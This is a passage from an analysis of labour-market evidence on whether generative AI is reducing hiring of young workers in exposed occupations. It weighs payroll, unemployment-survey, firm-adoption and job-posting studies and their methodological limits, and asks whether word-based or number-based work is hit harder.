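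The two sides disagree less about timing than they seem to. According to Stanford's dashboard, the earliest declines probably had causes other than AI, because under the broadest set of controls the declines become statistically significant only in 2024. Evidence from 2022 is therefore a good reason not to date AI's effects from ChatGPT's release, but it cannot show what happened once companies had better models and more experience with them.

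A general lack of vacancies may also be hurting young people. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which companies keep their staff but create few openings, which hurts people without a job most. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults than for other workers at every level of education.

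A general slump does not explain why young people did worse in exposed jobs than in others. One possible reason is that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their new staff enter the labour market at 22 or later, when hiring is slow. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree. The St. Louis Fed has itself published evidence on the other side, in *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, which attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in its district to demand for AI jobs.

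### Evidence from workplaces, pay and vacancies

A more direct test compares the hiring of young people at employers that use AI and employers that don't. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises two studies with conflicting results. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age as in the United States, but the changes at individual companies were unrelated to whether the company encouraged AI use. In the United States, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI, relative to those that did not, while senior employment hardly changed.

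The Danish result is evidence against AI being the cause, because companies that don't encourage AI should have less reason to cut junior jobs. But their staff may use chatbots anyway, and their managers may stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do. The American study counts companies as adopters if they advertise jobs dedicated to generative AI, and such companies may differ from others in many ways. Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment in that study began to flatten in mid-2022. They also report no measurable effect on earnings in the latest Danish data, even though nearly everyone uses chatbots in workplaces that support them.

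In the United States, pay in exposed occupations may have risen. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) uses the Current Population Survey up to August 2025 to compare occupations of above-median exposure with the rest. An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate showed unemployment rising by 1.2 percentage points more in the exposed occupations than in the rest. But the two groups were already on different trends before ChatGPT, so the parallel trends assumption failed.

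Chen and colleagues therefore matched each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed ones whose earlier ups and downs had been similar. With this comparison, the estimated rise in unemployment shrank to 0.2 points, and weekly earnings rose by $89 in 2010 prices. They think that AI made these workers more productive and that employers competed for them.

Pay could also have risen because companies hired fewer beginners, which raises the average by itself. In April 2024, the survey also changed how it records very high earnings. It had recorded anything above $2,884 a week as $2,884, and then began using the average for the top 3% of earners. Exposed occupations are better paid, so this change alone could have raised their recorded earnings more than those of other occupations, and their earnings rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025.

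Job advertisements in Texas suggest weaker demand for workers in exposed occupations. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a study by Dodini and Smith for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared occupations within the same industry. For each additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate, job postings were about 5% lower by the end of 2023 and 8% lower by early 2025, relative to less exposed occupations. Existing companies cut their postings by similar amounts, so new companies that need fewer staff do not explain the fall.

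Dodini and Smith calculate that AI reduced all online job postings in Texas by about 2.6% in 2025. They derive this total from the fall in postings for exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones, which requires assuming that AI had no effect on openings in unexposed occupations. The timing is also disputed. Frank and colleagues cite research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, based on the same company's vacancy data, which found that postings for exposed jobs began falling relative to other postings before ChatGPT. It also found that senior postings fell about as much as junior ones.

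Another approach is to compare white-collar employment with its pre-pandemic trend. This can detect a loss that affects every kind of office job, which a comparison between office workers would miss. But it can't show what caused the loss, and its estimate of the loss is accurate only if the old trend would otherwise have continued.

### Words against numbers

None of these studies tests whether jobs that depend on words are losing more than jobs that depend on numbers. They rank occupations by exposure, which puts both kinds in the same group. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) gives mathematicians, programmers, proofreaders, translators and writers as examples of the most exposed jobs.

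The test of codified knowledge does not separate them either. The instructions for the model that scored the job titles list mathematics, programming and English as examples of codified knowledge, and education and training as an example of tacit knowledge. If the theory is right, experienced teachers should fare better than newly qualified programmers and copywriters.

Excluding computer occupations hardly changed the payroll gap, so young people must also be losing ground in other exposed jobs. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, marketing specialists and public relations specialists, who work with words, numbers or both. In the unemployment records, risk rose in computing and mathematics, but also in office work, business and finance, and engineering. The evidence is indirect, but this looks more like a problem for office work in general than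 for work with words or work with numbers in particular.

Stanford's dashboard also shows that employment in the most exposed fifth has been shrinking by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% for young men. Most of this difference also appears in the least exposed jobs, where employment has grown by 1.3% a year for young women and 2.7% for young men. The difference is therefore weak evidence that less technical jobs are declining faster, even though men in the most exposed fifth are more likely to do technical work such as software development.

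The payroll records identify more than 730 occupations, so researchers could compare large groups of word-based and number-based jobs. But they would learn little about technical writers, because the sample covers about 3% of American employees and probably contains around 1,300 technical writers, of whom perhaps 100 are aged 22 to 25. The records also leave out freelancers, who lost much of their writing and translation work soon after ChatGPT's release, so the data could make writing look safer than it is.

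The payroll study puts primary and secondary teachers in the middle fifth for AI exposure, so they belong to the less exposed group in the 19% comparison. If AI reduced the hiring of young teachers, that group would grow more slowly, and the comparison would understate the losses among young programmers and marketers.
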